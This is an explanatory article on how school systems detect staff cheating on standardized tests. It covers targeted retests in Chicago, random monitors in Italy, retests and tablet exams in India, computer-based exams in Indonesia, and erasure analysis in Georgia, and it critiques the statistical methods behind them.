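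The 13.9 points may still include some regression to the mean, because the random classes hadn't made unusual gains. The "gains only" classes, which had, rose by half a point in reading on the retest, so regression seems to have been negligible. However, the two groups weren't well matched, since the suspected classes had gained 28.8 points and the "gains only" classes 20.6. The comparison is fairer in math, where they had gained 30.0 and 28.8 points respectively. On the math retest, the suspected classes fell by 10.7 points and the "gains only" classes by 3.3, a difference of 7.4 points, or about half a year's learning.

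The relationship between gains and later drops offers another way to allow for regression to the mean. Among all the retested classes, each extra point gained since 2001 was associated with an extra drop of about 0.2 points, after accounting for odd answers. The most suspicious classes had gained 14.3 points more in reading than the random ones, so if the whole relationship were regression to the mean, it would explain about three of the 13.9 points and leave 11. Even three is probably too many, because the relationship almost disappeared when Jacob and Levitt looked only at unsuspected classes.

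The "odd answers only" group may be the best evidence against regression to the mean as the explanation for the falling scores. Its gains had been close to average, so regression should have had little effect, but its scores fell by about nine points in reading and more than ten in math.

Noise mostly averages out over a group of classes but not for a single class, so the experiment is much better evidence that the method works than that any one teacher cheated.

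### Targeted and random selection

Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated in about 200 of the district's almost 7,000 classrooms each year. If the district had picked all 120 classes for retesting at random, it could have expected to include about 3.4 where staff cheated (120 × 200 / 7,000). At the 4 to 5 percent rate Jacob and Levitt estimated from the older data, it could have expected five or six. The handful of large drops among 142 classes in the 1990s is about what one would expect at these rates.

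The district chose 72 classes to retest based on their answers, and scores in 29 of them fell by an average of more than a full grade level across the subjects they retook. A random selection of 72 classes would have included about two where staff had cheated. Even if some of the 29 were innocent, targeting was many times more efficient than retesting at random.

Choosing classrooms by their answer patterns as well as their gains was also better than the district's previous policy of choosing by gains alone. That policy would have sent testers to many of the "gains only" classes, where they would have annoyed good teachers only to find that their students' results were good. The answer patterns made it possible to distinguish large gains produced by cheating from those produced by good teaching before the retest.

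Comparison classrooms took up 41 of the 117 retests. The district left 32 suspected classes on the researchers' list untested, so it had enough retests to cover all of them if it had skipped the comparison classrooms. But without those classrooms, it would have had no good answer to a teacher who said the children hadn't tried on the retest.

Targeted retesting does not show how much cheating the method misses. To measure that, the district would have needed to retest a large random sample of classes that looked normal, but it retested only 24, in one subject or section each. If staff had cheated undetected in one in 50 such classes, a sample of 24 would most likely include none of them.

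### Which odd answers predicted a drop

With two scores for the same class, Jacob and Levitt could also check their measures of odd answers, which they had combined without knowing which ones worked best. They had 316 results, each for one class on one subject test.

Scores in the most suspicious 1 percent of classes on the combined measure fell by 14.2 points more than scores in classes below the 90th percentile. In classes between the 90th and 98th percentiles, they fell by only 4.3 points more. Because the large drops were concentrated near the very top, a district that investigated every class in the top tenth would mostly find small drops.

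Counting how many of the four measures were extreme worked better than combining their ranks. Scores fell by an extra 4.3 points in classes in the top 1 percent on one measure, 8.1 points on two, 11.3 on three, and 21.1 on all four.

The individual measures were far from equal. When Jacob and Levitt included all four in the same calculation, being in the top 1 percent had these effects:

- Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong predicted an extra drop of 9.6 points.
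- A high overall similarity between pupils' answers predicted 5.3 points.
- Identical blocks of answers predicted 3.0 points, which was only borderline significant.
- Similarity that varied a lot from question to question predicted 1.8 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers suggested changing the weights to match and perhaps dropping the last measure. Odd answers in other subjects added surprisingly little. Even a class that was extreme on every measure in its three other tests could expect to lose only about five more points.

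Most of the classes behind these results were chosen because their answers were odd. Jacob and Levitt warn that the same weights might not work as well across a whole district. They also had no second round of retests on which to try the improved formula.

### The 29 investigations

The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest drops, analyzing erasures and visiting the schools. The retest couldn't show who had cheated, because many people besides the class's own teacher could have had access to the answer sheets, including the colleague who supervised the exam, the test coordinator and the principal. In principle, pupils who had copied from one another would also do worse under strict supervision.

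At two schools, scores dropped sharply in so many classes that Jacob and Levitt thought administrators were probably responsible. Elsewhere, it seemed more likely that teachers had acted on their own. But the district had avoided retesting many classes in the same school, which made it harder to detect cheating organized by administrators.

By late 2002, according to The Chicago Reporter, the school board had investigated 14 schools. Six teachers and one aide at four of them faced dismissal, and principals at three schools were to be reprimanded for lapses in test security. The board had cleared two schools and was still investigating five. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that the six teachers had already been fired.

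The district's spokesman also told The Chicago Reporter that about 150 classes had taken retests after the model flagged them. Jacob and Levitt counted 117 retested classes, including 41 that were in the experiment because the model had not flagged them. The spokesman may have counted other retests or given an imprecise figure.

It's unclear how many people lost their jobs. The investigations were unfinished when Jacob and Levitt wrote about them in Education Next more than a year later. *The Cheating Curve*, a summary from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, says only that the district disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some. Duncan told Levitt in the Freakonomics interview that officials had expected lawsuits, but that almost nobody contested the evidence and teachers "just resigned". If so, a count of dismissals would miss many of the teachers who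 left.

Still, six teachers and an aide are far fewer than 29 classes, and the researchers thought staff cheated in about 200 classes each year. But those seven people are more than the district had disciplined for cheating in the previous ten years.

### Whether cheating declined afterward

The retests might have mattered most by deterring other teachers from cheating. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt proposed measuring this effect on the next year's exam. Their Education Next article reported that a "preliminary analysis" of the 2003 results suggested a decline in cheating, but gave no figures. In the later interview with Duncan, Levitt said that cheating had fallen a lot, again without giving data. Duncan said only that the firings were enough to send a message and to try to reduce cheating. Popular retellings put the decline at more than 30 percent but don't show the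 calculation.

A decline is plausible, since the district had publicly punished people for cheating, which had almost never carried a penalty before. But the early analysis can't have used the full detection method, which needs scores from the following year, because pupils didn't take the 2004 exam until after the article appeared. Fewer flags could also mean that staff had learned to cheat more carefully, since the researchers had by then published the answer patterns they looked for. A second round of retests with a random sample could have shown whether staff were cheating less or hiding it better.

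## Other retests and randomly placed monitors

Chicago's 2002 experiment mostly retested classes already under suspicion, so it couldn't show how much cheating inflated scores across the city. Other school systems have also changed who gave the exam or who handled the answers, and several chose the schools or classes at random.

### Retests of schools under suspicion

Chicago had tried something similar in the mid-1980s. Carole Perlman, later the district's testing director, picked out 23 schools using four kinds of evidence: high rates of erasures, odd patterns of rising scores, tips, and orders for far more blank answer sheets than a school needed. With a spare sheet, someone can copy out a pupil's answers, correct a few and leave no erasures. Perlman added 17 comparison schools and gave all 40 a different form of the test under tighter control. Jacob and Levitt report that the suspect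 schools did much worse than the comparison schools, but they give no figures. Perlman's retest, like the 2002 experiment, had a comparison group. But it had only one group of suspect schools, so unlike the later five-group design, it couldn't show which kind of suspicion best predicts a drop in scores.

In 1996, Stratfield Elementary, an award-winning school in Fairfield, Connecticut, was suspected of cheating. The company that scored its exam found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district, and 89 percent of them changed a wrong answer to a right one. Scores fell significantly when the pupils took a retest. That autumn, The Chicago Reporter noted that a crime lab, a retired judge, a testing expert and a team of private investigators had not yet identified a culprit. It was still possible that bright pupils had made a lot of mistakes and corrected them.

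The lower retest scores are evidence against that explanation, since pupils who catch their own mistakes once should be able to do it again. But pupils may try less hard the second time, or do badly because of the scandal at their school.

In 2003, the publisher of the TerraNova, one of Philadelphia's standardized tests, noticed a suspicious pattern of answers in a single classroom. The district investigated, retested the class and concluded that cheating had occurred. The teacher served an unpaid suspension, according to *As pressure grows to raise scores, how do districts spot cheating?*, an article in The Notebook, a Philadelphia education newspaper.

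The district's main safeguard had been to send 65 to 70 trained monitors, unannounced, to randomly chosen classrooms. Their visits led to about six investigations a year, but the only serious case the district identified in two years came from the publisher's analysis. A few dozen monitors can't visit most of a large district's classrooms, and staff are unlikely to cheat in front of them. Random visits are more useful for measuring cheating than for catching it, if someone compares the scores of the visited classes with those of the rest.

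### Pittsburgh's check on its own gains

In Pittsburgh, people doubted the whole district's results. Between 1980 and 1984, the share of pupils scoring at or above the national norm in math rose from 53 to 74 percent, and reading and language scores also rose. The district's testing director and superintendent decided to check the results with a second exam, which they describe in LeMahieu and Wallace (1985), *Establishing the Credibility of Test Results*.

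They chose not to look for individual cheaters. They reasoned that among thousands of teachers somebody is probably breaking the rules, and that catching that person would seem to confirm every rumor without showing whether the district's figures were wrong. They also worried that schools would stop cooperating with a testing office that policed them. They intended their retest to vindicate honest results, like the one that cleared pupils at Garfield High School in Los Angeles.

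The district drew classes at random from every elementary school, so that about one pupil in ten took a second exam in a given subject. The regular exam was the California Achievement Test. The second was the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, whose publisher had worked out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Pupils took the exams a day apart, half of them starting with the regular exam and half with the other, so that practice and fatigue would affect both equally. Observers collected the Comprehensive Test two days ahead, brought it to the school on test day, watched the teacher give it, and took everything away right afterward.

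On the regular exam, 74 percent of pupils reached the norm in math, 71 percent in language and 57 percent in reading. The estimates from the secure exam were 73, 74 and 53 percent. LeMahieu and Wallace concluded that the public could trust the district's results.

Their conclusion is reasonable for the district as a whole, but the check was too coarse to rule out a good deal of cheating. If cheating in 5 percent of classes had lifted an extra fifth of their pupils above the norm, the district's figure would have risen by only one percentage point, less than the differences in reading and language. The two tests were also similar in structure, so the check would not have detected gains from drilling pupils on the format. The people vouching for the results were also responsible for them, although they published enough of their method for others to judge it.

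### What random selection can measure

Pittsburgh's exam and Chicago's 2002 retest measure different things. If a district retests 50 suspicious classes and 40 do badly, the district's overall cheating rate could still be 1 percent or 10 percent.

Monitoring randomly selected classes gives an estimate of cheating across the whole system. Suppose a state sends outside monitors to 500 classes chosen at random from 10,000. On average, those classes should resemble the others in ability, teaching and luck. If they score four points lower, and the monitors' presence doesn't make honest pupils do worse, cheating adds about four points to the average unmonitored class. Regression to the mean isn't a problem, because nobody chose the classes for their high scores. Monitoring also has an advantage over a retest because it takes place during the official exam, so pupils have the same reasons to try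 as everyone else.

But this comparison can't identify a cheat. A monitored class has a score that is presumably honest, and an unmonitored class has one that may not be, but no class has both. Nor does the average say directly how many classes were involved, because it combines two unknowns:

Average inflation = share of classes where staff cheat × average points added in those classes

An average of four points could mean that staff added 40 points in a tenth of the classes or 10 points in two-fifths of them. Researchers need other evidence, such as answer patterns, to tell which happened. They also need monitors to be assigned by lottery. Sending monitors only to suspected schools, as in Georgia in 2010, may prevent cheating there, but the results can't be generalized to the rest of the state.

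### Official scores in Madhya Pradesh

A retest can also use a representative sample, as one did in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Every year, the state tests all pupils in grades 1 to 8 of its public schools, some six or seven million children. Their own schools give and grade the exam. In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) compared pupils' recorded answers from January 2017 in 283 schools with the answers the same pupils gave a month later. The multiple-choice questions were the same, but surveyors hired by the researchers supervised the retest.

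In math, pupils answered 25 percent of the questions correctly on the retest, compared with 64 percent in the official records. In Hindi, they got 38 percent right on the retest and 72 percent officially. The gap was larger for weaker pupils. In Hindi, it was more than 40 percentage points for the lowest tenth and less than 15 for the highest.

These gaps are far too large to be noise, but lower effort could explain some of them. Pupils would get about 25 percent right by guessing if each question had four choices, so the math retest alone can't show whether children didn't know the answers or didn't try. Pupils also had time to prepare for the official exam, which was announced in advance, while the retest was a surprise.

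Singh and Berg also had evidence from observers, who visited 51 classrooms in other schools during the official exam and saw pupils copying in 50 of them. The teacher left the room for part of the exam in 20 classrooms, and teachers commonly gave hints or helped pupils correct their answers.

The other evidence came from grade 8, where the state had introduced several versions of the test booklet and sent the answers to a different school for grading. If the gap came from low effort on the retest, these changes to the official exam should not have affected it. Instead, the math gap was about half the 54-point gap in grade 7, and the Hindi gap fell from about 36 points to 9. This argument assumes that grade 8 pupils reduced their effort on the retest as much as younger pupils did, which seems likely in the same schools.

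In math, a correct answer on the official test barely predicted whether a pupil could answer the same question a month later. In grades without the extra safeguards, it raised the chance by only 4.3 percentage points. But schools and pupils that ranked high on the official test also tended to rank high on the retest, so the official results could still help compare schools even though they badly overstated what children knew.

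The study's main weakness is that only about 53 percent of pupils were present for the unannounced retest, while nearly all were present for the official exam. Those at the retest had slightly better official scores than the rest. Since cheating helped weak pupils more, the absence of many weak pupils probably made the estimate too low.

No one's pay or promotion, and no pupil's advancement, formally depended on these scores. One teacher told the researchers that reporting poor results would bring "someone here from the administration with a stick". Inflating scores carried no penalty, while honest reporting took effort and could bring trouble. Cheating can therefore occur without the high stakes that led to it in Chicago.

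### Monitors in Italian classrooms

Italy's national tests of reading and math also had no formal consequences for teachers when researchers began to study them. Teachers gave the exam at their own schools. Then, without extra pay, they had to copy each pupil's answers onto a machine-readable sheet and send it to INVALSI, the national testing agency. To get some reliable data, INVALSI sent outside examiners, many of them retired teachers, to a random sample of schools. The examiners supervised the exam and, in the classes assigned to them, copied out the answers themselves.

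Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2013), in *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, studied the 2010 tests, when examiners went to about 2,000 of roughly 30,000 classes. In fifth-grade math, the share of correct answers was 3.6 percentage points lower in classes with an examiner than in schools without one, a difference of about 5.5 percent. The difference was 2.6 percent in the north of the country and 8.9 percent in the south.

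An unfamiliar examiner could have made the ten-year-olds nervous, so Bertoni and colleagues looked at a questionnaire that INVALSI gave the fifth-graders. Pupils with an examiner reported being no more anxious than other pupils, and if anything somewhat calmer. Scores also varied more within the monitored classes, and pupils chose a wider range of answers, as one would expect if an examiner stopped pupils from copying or teachers from giving everyone the same answers. Nervousness might lower a class's scores, but there is no obvious reason it would make the pupils' answers less alike.

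The 3.6 points are an average over all classes. If cheating added 20 points wherever it occurred, it would have occurred in about 18 percent of classes, or in 9 percent if it added 40 points.

*In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2016) covers three years of tests and about 140,000 classes in grades 2 and 5. It compares all the classes in institutions that INVALSI selected for monitoring with all those in other institutions, whether or not a monitor sat in the particular class. It also counts classes that a statistical method flagged for unusually high scores, little variation between pupils, few blanks and similar answers. The table shows how much lower scores were, and how many fewer classes were flagged, in the institutions selected for monitoring.

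| | All Italy | North and center | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math score, in standard deviations | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Language score, in standard deviations | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Share of classes flagged in math, overall | 6.4% | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| Change in that share, in percentage points | −2.9 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

Angrist and colleagues think teachers cheated mostly to avoid work. Pupils had little reason to cheat, since they never received their individual scores. In southern classes where scores appeared false, the answer sheets had nearly every question right, easy or hard. A teacher trying to raise scores without attracting attention would probably change only some of the harder answers. These teachers seem to have filled in whole answer sheets without looking at what the pupils had written.

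False scores also made small classes in southern Italy look more effective than they were. Having ten fewer pupils appeared to raise math scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but this benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for false scores. Scores were more likely to be false in small classes, perhaps because one teacher did the copying alone, while several shared the work in a large class.

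### Effects on unmonitored classes

An examiner in one classroom also seemed to make other classes in the school more honest. Bertoni and colleagues divided the effect into two parts:

- The *direct effect* is the difference between monitored and unmonitored classes in the same school. In fifth-grade math it was 2.8 percentage points.
- The *indirect effect* is the difference between unmonitored classes in schools with an examiner and classes in schools without one. It was 0.8 points.

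Together they add up to the full 3.6 points. Researchers who compared only classes in the same school would miss more than a fifth of the inflation, because the unmonitored classes there were also somewhat more honest than usual.

Teachers may have feared that the examiner would look in on them, although they knew the examiner was assigned to a particular class. Bertoni and colleagues also suggest that teachers wanted to avoid conflict with a colleague whose honest scores would look poor beside their inflated ones.

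The exact split is uncertain. Angrist and colleagues found that examiners were much more likely to end up in large classes, so their placement within an institution was not random. They also say that Bertoni and colleagues confused schools with institutions, which can include several schools. The earlier study adjusted for class size, but classes with and without examiners may still have differed in other ways. The comparison between institutions with and without examiners doesn't have this problem, so the overall effect is better established than the spillover.

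### Moving the exam onto computers

Sending a monitor to every class is expensive, so some governments have instead tried to make cheating harder by replacing paper exams. Singh (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *Myths of Official Measurement*, tested this in one district of Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state. A lottery assigned groups of neighboring schools to take the same fourth-grade exams on paper or on tablets. School staff gave the paper exam in 768 schools. In 1,694 others, a local education official brought the tablets and took them away afterward. The paper exam already had some protection against cheating, since the booklet came in three versions and was graded outside the school.

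Pupils who took the exam on paper scored 21 to 28 percentage points higher than those who used tablets, depending on the subject. The tablet group might have been unused to the device, so the researchers returned to 117 schools from both groups within two weeks and gave a supervised paper exam. Pupils who had first taken the exam on paper scored 16 to 20 points lower on the retest. Those who had used tablets scored 2 to 4 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance or slight difficulty with the device. The retest suggests that most of the gap between paper and tablets came from cheating.

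The retest also made it possible to check the Italian method of flagging classes, which flagged 38 to 43 percent of classrooms that took the exam on paper and only 2 to 5 percent of those that used tablets. Official scores were 17 to 21 points above the retest in flagged schools and differed little from it, on average, in the others. Singh (2024), in *Improving Administrative Data at Scale*, the published version of the study, concludes that such flags could monitor a whole school system cheaply. The results are promising for estimating how widespread cheating is, but agreement on average doesn't show that the method is right about any one school.

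The experiment can't separate the effect of the tablets from that of the official who brought them. Tablets showed pupils one question at a time, which made copying harder, and teachers couldn't change answers afterward. But the official's presence may also have reduced cheating, as the examiners' presence did in Italy. The study covered a single round of testing, so schools had no time to find ways around the new system.

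Indonesia provides evidence from a longer period and from exams with higher stakes. *How big is the problem* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2019) reports that the country's national exams affected admission to the next level of school and that pupils had to pass them to graduate until 2016. Teachers and pupils in many schools shared answers during the exam. In 2015, the government began replacing paper exams with computer-based ones that drew questions from a server and gave each pupil a different version, which made a shared list of answers useless, according to RISE (2020), an education research program.

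Schools switched to computer-based exams at different times between 2015 and 2019, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) report in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* that test scores fell by half a standard deviation after the switch. The schools that switched early weren't chosen at random and may have differed from the rest, for instance by having more computers. Unfamiliarity with computers could also have lowered scores. But according to RISE, schools whose paper answers had shown little sign of cheating scored about the same on both kinds of exam, so the computers themselves are unlikely to have caused most of the fall.

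Scores then recovered within two years, according to *From Cheating to Learning*, an earlier version of the study. As the title suggests, pupils may have begun to study harder once cheating stopped working. Or they may have become used to the format or found new ways to cheat. A supervised retest after the recovery could help separate real learning from new cheating.

The Indonesian reform also seems to have affected schools that still used paper exams. The working paper found that these schools cheated less when more schools in their district had moved to computers. Examiners were not going to visit them, so the researchers suggest that cheating had become less socially acceptable. Staff may also have worried that inflated scores would stand out next to honest scores from neighboring schools.

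### Scores just above the pass mark in New York

When an exam has a pass mark, researchers can estimate how common cheating is from the scores alone, without a monitor or retest. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and about 1,000 pupils would normally get each score near it. If the records show 600 pupils at 64 and 1,400 at 65, graders probably raised about 400 pupils from 64 to 65. This method can't identify which of the 1,400 earned their 65, and it misses any cheating away from the pass mark.

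Thomas Dee, Brian Jacob and colleagues found this kind of bunching in New York's Regents exams, which high-school pupils take to earn a diploma. Staff at the pupils' own schools graded the exams and could raise a 64 to a 65. Angrist and colleagues note that the inflation appeared unrelated to pressure from No Child Left Behind, so graders may have been trying to help individual pupils more than their schools. The bunching ended after New York changed how it graded the exams. Local grading stopped in 2013, though pupils still took the exams at their own schools.

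## Counting answers changed from wrong to right

The Regents results showed roughly how many scores graders had raised, but not whose. An erased pencil mark is more direct evidence, because it shows that somebody changed the answer to a particular question on a particular pupil's sheet. Erasure analysis counts these changes. Georgia documented its program unusually well, starting with the spring 2009 tests in reading, language arts and math for grades 1 to 8. The results of that first analysis led investigators to Atlanta.

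### From pencil marks to counts

Erasing a pencil mark leaves some graphite behind. An infrared scanner picks up the graphite but not the printed form, so the residue is easier to see in the scan than by eye. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement, the state agency that audits Georgia's schools, describes the process in its *Erasure Analysis Process Overview* (2016). Software gives every bubble a darkness value from 0 to 15. It treats 0 to 2 as bare paper, 3 and 4 as too light to be answers, and 5 or more as real marks. After identifying the pupil's answer, it reports any lighter bubble with a value of at least 3 as a possible erasure.

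Suppose bubble C on one question has a value of 12 and bubble A has a value of 4. The software records C as the answer and A as an erased answer. If C is correct, the change is wrong-to-right. If A is correct, it is right-to-wrong, and if neither is correct, it is wrong-to-wrong.

Scanners can count smudges as erasures and miss very thorough erasures. CTB/McGraw-Hill, which scored the 2009 tests, checked for such errors by having people review the wrong-to-right changes on 19,487 papers from 17 schools. They confirmed over 96 percent, according to the office's *Statewide Analysis* (2010), and the company attributed the rest to stray marks. The governor's special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, report in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* that they recounted thousands of sheets by hand and found more changes than the scanner had, because the company had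 set it to ignore the faintest marks. The counts are therefore fairly accurate and, if anything, a little low, but they can't show who changed the answers.

To recognize an unusual count, investigators need to know how often honest pupils change answers. Audrey Qualls of the University of Iowa studied this on the Iowa Tests when little was known about how to detect staff tampering from erasures (Viadero, 2001, *In Short*). Georgia's figures show that wrong-to-right changes are rare. In 2009, pupils there averaged between 0.81 and 1.91 per test, depending on the grade and subject. In fourth-grade reading, at least half the pupils had none, and only about one in twenty had more than four.

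Most changes are improvements even without cheating, because pupils usually change an answer after noticing a mistake. *Multilevel Detection of Possible Test Tampering Through Erasure Analysis* (Qin, 2016) examined 35,280 eighth-graders who took a 45-question reading test in a southeastern state. About 57 percent made at least one wrong-to-right change, twice the share who made a right-to-wrong one. Fewer than 1 in 200 made five or more.

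### Georgia's 2009 rule

The state compared each class's average number of wrong-to-right changes per pupil with the average for all pupils in Georgia in the same grade and subject. It flagged a class if its average exceeded

μ + 3σ/√n

where μ is the state average, σ is the standard deviation among individual pupils, and n is the number of pupils in the class. The square root is there because averages vary less than individuals do. One pupil with four changes is unremarkable, but 20 pupils averaging four would be very strange. The quantity σ/√n, called the standard error, measures how much the averages of classes of size n would vary if chance alone had assigned the pupils to them.

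In fourth-grade reading, the state average was 0.99 wrong-to-right changes per pupil, with a standard deviation of 1.64. For a class of 20, the standard error is 1.64/√20, or 0.37, and the threshold is 0.99 + 3 × 0.37, or about 2.09. Such a class would be expected to have about 20 wrong-to-right changes in total, and the state would flag it at 42. If it averaged eight changes per pupil, it would be about 19 standard errors above the state average. The threshold is higher for small classes (3.19 for five pupils) because one or two children can move the average more.

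The analysis covered 152,986 classrooms in 1,857 schools, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and flagged about 4 percent of the classrooms. The state then sorted schools by the share of their classrooms with flags:

| Level of concern | Classrooms flagged | Share of schools |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% or fewer | 80% |
| Minimal | 6–10% | 10% |
| Moderate | 11–24% | 6% |
| Severe | 25% or more | 4% |

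The "clear" category allowed for a few innocent outliers. Kathleen Mathers, who ran the office, said in The Hechinger Report's *In Georgia, test answer erasures triggered criminal probe* that what mattered was the number of flags in one building: "That just doesn't happen in nature." Confessions supported her view in Dougherty County, which had the state's second-highest share of flagged classes, after Atlanta. Bowers, Wilson and Hyde examined 11 schools there, concluded that cheating had occurred in all of them, and obtained confessions in eight.

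### How rare a flag really was

The special investigators wrote that a class had only a 1 in 370 chance of being three standard deviations from the average by coincidence. That two-sided figure counts classes with unusually few changes as well as unusually many, but the state flagged only those with unusually many. On a bell curve, the chance of landing that far above the average is half as large, about 1 in 740, so by that measure the investigators understated how unusual a flag was.

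A larger error runs the other way. The formula treats the pupils in a class as independent draws from the whole state, but classmates share a teacher, a room and a set of instructions. If one teacher tells everyone to go back and check their work and another collects the papers early, the first class will have more erasures without any cheating. When classmates resemble one another, class averages vary more than the formula assumes. If the correlation between classmates is ρ, the true standard error is larger by a factor of

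√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 pupils and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is √1.95, or about 1.4, so a class that appears to be three standard errors out is only about 2.1 out. The table shows how many honest classes the rule would flag at different correlations if every class had 20 pupils and the averages followed a bell curve.

| Correlation between classmates | A nominal 3 is really | Chance that an honest class gets a flag | Expected flags among 152,986 honest classes |
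|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | about 200 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 1 in 63 | about 2,400 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 1 in 26 | about 6,000 |

Georgia flagged about 6,100. A modest correlation of 0.10 could therefore produce the whole 4 percent without anyone cheating, so the statewide total by itself is weak evidence of cheating.

The results from later years are better evidence. Over the next five years, the same rule flagged between 1.1 and 2 percent of classrooms, according to the office's 2015 report on the state's Criterion-Referenced Competency Tests, *Comprehensive 2014 CRCT Analysis*. The number of schools with enough flags to raise concern fell from 369 in 2009 to 104 in 2014. Honest classroom habits probably didn't change that much in a year or two, but the state had begun sending monitors to suspect schools. The later figures suggest that the rule flags perhaps 1 or 2 percent of classes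 even when teachers are honest. That is roughly ten times what the formula predicts, but well below the rate in 2009.

The correction matters much less for the most extreme classes. With a correlation of 0.05, the class averaging eight changes would still be almost 14 standard errors from the mean. But the odds that people quoted assume independence. The investigators put the chance of a score of seven at 1 in 390 billion. With the same correlation it would be about 1 in 4 million, and neither number is the probability that the staff were innocent.

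The formula also assumes that class averages follow a bell curve, which CTB/McGraw-Hill acknowledged was true only for large classes. Individual counts are very lopsided. Most fourth-graders had at most one wrong-to-right change in reading, while the highest count was 36. In a small class, one pupil with a count that high can pull the average far above what a bell curve would predict.

Widespread cheating makes the rule less sensitive, because the state average and standard deviation include the altered sheets. Suppose honest pupils average 0.85 changes with a standard deviation of 1.3, but staff have altered 2 percent of the sheets in the state, and those sheets average eight changes with a standard deviation of 3. The average for all pupils rises to 0.99 and the standard deviation to about 1.7. The threshold for a class of 20 then rises from about 1.7 to 2.1, and the rule misses some classes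 with milder cheating. As cheating declines, the threshold should fall, which makes the drop in flags after 2009 more impressive.

One remedy is to take the baseline from schools that nobody suspects. The office's earlier *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) did this for fifth-grade math on Georgia's 2008 summer make-up exam. Pupils in the comparison sample averaged 0.75 wrong-to-right changes, while the averages at five suspect schools ranged from 1.77 to 15.19.

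### Innocent erasures

Pupils most often change an answer because they have reconsidered it. This rarely produces enough changes to flag a class, but two other causes can. A pupil who skips question 12 may put the answer to question 13 in its row and continue that way down the page. If the pupil notices the mistake after answering question 30, he or she has to move 18 answers, many of them from a wrong bubble to a right one. Another pupil who is running short of time may fill in the last ten rows at random, then find a few minutes to work through the questions.

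Honest pupils average only about one wrong-to-right change, so a single child's answer sheet can cause a whole class to be flagged. In the fourth-grade example, 22 extra changes on one sheet would flag the class of 20. Caveon, a test-security company, considers this a substantial flaw in any rigid cutoff of three standard deviations.

Georgia's auditors give a real example under an invented school name. A fifth-grade math class of 22 pupils had 90 wrong-to-right changes, 6.7 standard errors above the state average. One pupil made 59 of them. The other 21 averaged about 1.5 each, which was not unusual, and the auditors cleared the class. They also report that only 38 percent of the other pupils' changes were wrong-to-right, but their counts imply 31 out of 44, or 70 percent. The case for clearing the class still rests mainly on the one pupil.

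In another case, the rule flagged four "classes" that each consisted of the same single child. The child erased often and made 59 changes on one test. Only 11 of those were from wrong to right, far fewer than someone with the answer key would have made.

The changes were more spread out in a class from the office's training slides, *Understanding CRCT Classroom Data File*. Its 20 pupils had 68 wrong-to-right changes, but three-quarters of them had at least one and none had more than nine, so a single misaligned sheet could not explain the pattern. The slides also recommend checking the correlation between pupils' total changes and their wrong-to-right changes, and treating anything above 0.90 as more suspicious. This correlation is a poor guide by itself. In the class with 59 changes on one pupil's sheet, that pupil alone would probably push it close to 1.

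The share of changes that go from wrong to right has a similar problem. The auditors generally worry when it exceeds 65 percent for a class. But Qin cites research on four large testing programs in which stronger pupils had a higher share, presumably because they are better at finding their mistakes. A strong class that checks its work could therefore look more suspicious than a weak one.

### Models of individual pupils

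Georgia's formula doesn't account for a pupil's ability or the difficulty of the questions. It would be odd for a weak pupil to correct three of the hardest questions, but not for a strong pupil to correct three easy ones. Several newer methods estimate ability and difficulty together, then calculate how surprising each pupil's changes are.

*Modeling Answer Changes on Test Items* (van der Linden and Jeon, 2012) models a test in two stages, in which the pupil first answers every question and then reviews the answers. For each question the pupil initially got wrong, the model estimates the chance that an honest review would correct it. Suppose there were three such questions, with chances of 10, 5 and 2 percent, and the pupil corrected two of them. Adding up the probabilities of every way to correct at least two gives about a 0.8 percent chance of this happening in an honest review. If the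 cutoff is 1 percent, the method flags the pupil.

Van der Linden worked at CTB/McGraw-Hill, and the two researchers tried the model on 2,555 third-graders who had taken a 65-question math test. Qin reports the results:

| Share of honest pupils the cutoff should flag | Share of pupils flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.62% |
| 1% | 1.29% |
| 0.1% | 0.47% |

Nobody knew whether any pupils had cheated, so these aren't error rates. But the researchers found no suspicious patterns among the flagged pupils, such as blocks of neighboring questions with unexpected corrections. If all the pupils were honest, the strictest cutoff flagged almost five times as many as it should have. The model also assumes that everyone has time to review every question. When many pupils don't, it underestimates how often an honest review corrects a mistake, so fast, able pupils who check their work look suspicious.

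The extra mathematics may not change much in practice. Qin applied this model to the eighth-grade reading test. Among pupils with at least two wrong-to-right changes, everyone the model flagged also stood out on a simple count of those changes.

The erasure detection index, which Wollack, Cohen and Eckerly developed, takes a different approach. It estimates a pupil's ability from the questions without erasures, predicts how many of the erased questions that pupil should have got right, and compares the prediction with the result:

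Index = (number right − number expected − 0.5) / standard error

The 0.5 is a small correction that makes false positives less likely. Suppose a pupil changed ten answers and had a 40 percent chance of getting each question right. The expected number of right answers is four, with a standard error of 1.55. If nine are right, the index is (9 − 4 − 0.5)/1.55, or 2.9, which an honest pupil should reach only about twice in 1,000 tests.

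Wollack and colleagues tested the index on simulated pupils taking a 50-question test, some of whom misaligned their sheets or ran out of time. Qin reports that the false-positive rate mostly stayed close to its target, except among the weakest fifth of pupils, whom staff have most reason to help. With cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5 percent, the index generally detected over 90 percent of altered sheets among the weaker three-fifths of pupils when someone had corrected 10 or 15 answers, and 68 percent when someone had corrected five. It is less sensitive for strong pupils, who would probably have got most of those questions right anyway.

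The index can also miss a pupil whose suspicious corrections are mixed with other changes. One pupil in Qin's data had 22 erasures, 8 of them wrong-to-right, and an index of only 0.48. When Qin counted only those 8, the index rose to 3.78. But that version counts only answers that ended up right, so the number of right answers will tend to exceed the prediction even for honest pupils. In the weakest quarter of pupils with at least two such changes, this version averaged 1.87, although an index of this kind should average about zero if nobody cheated.

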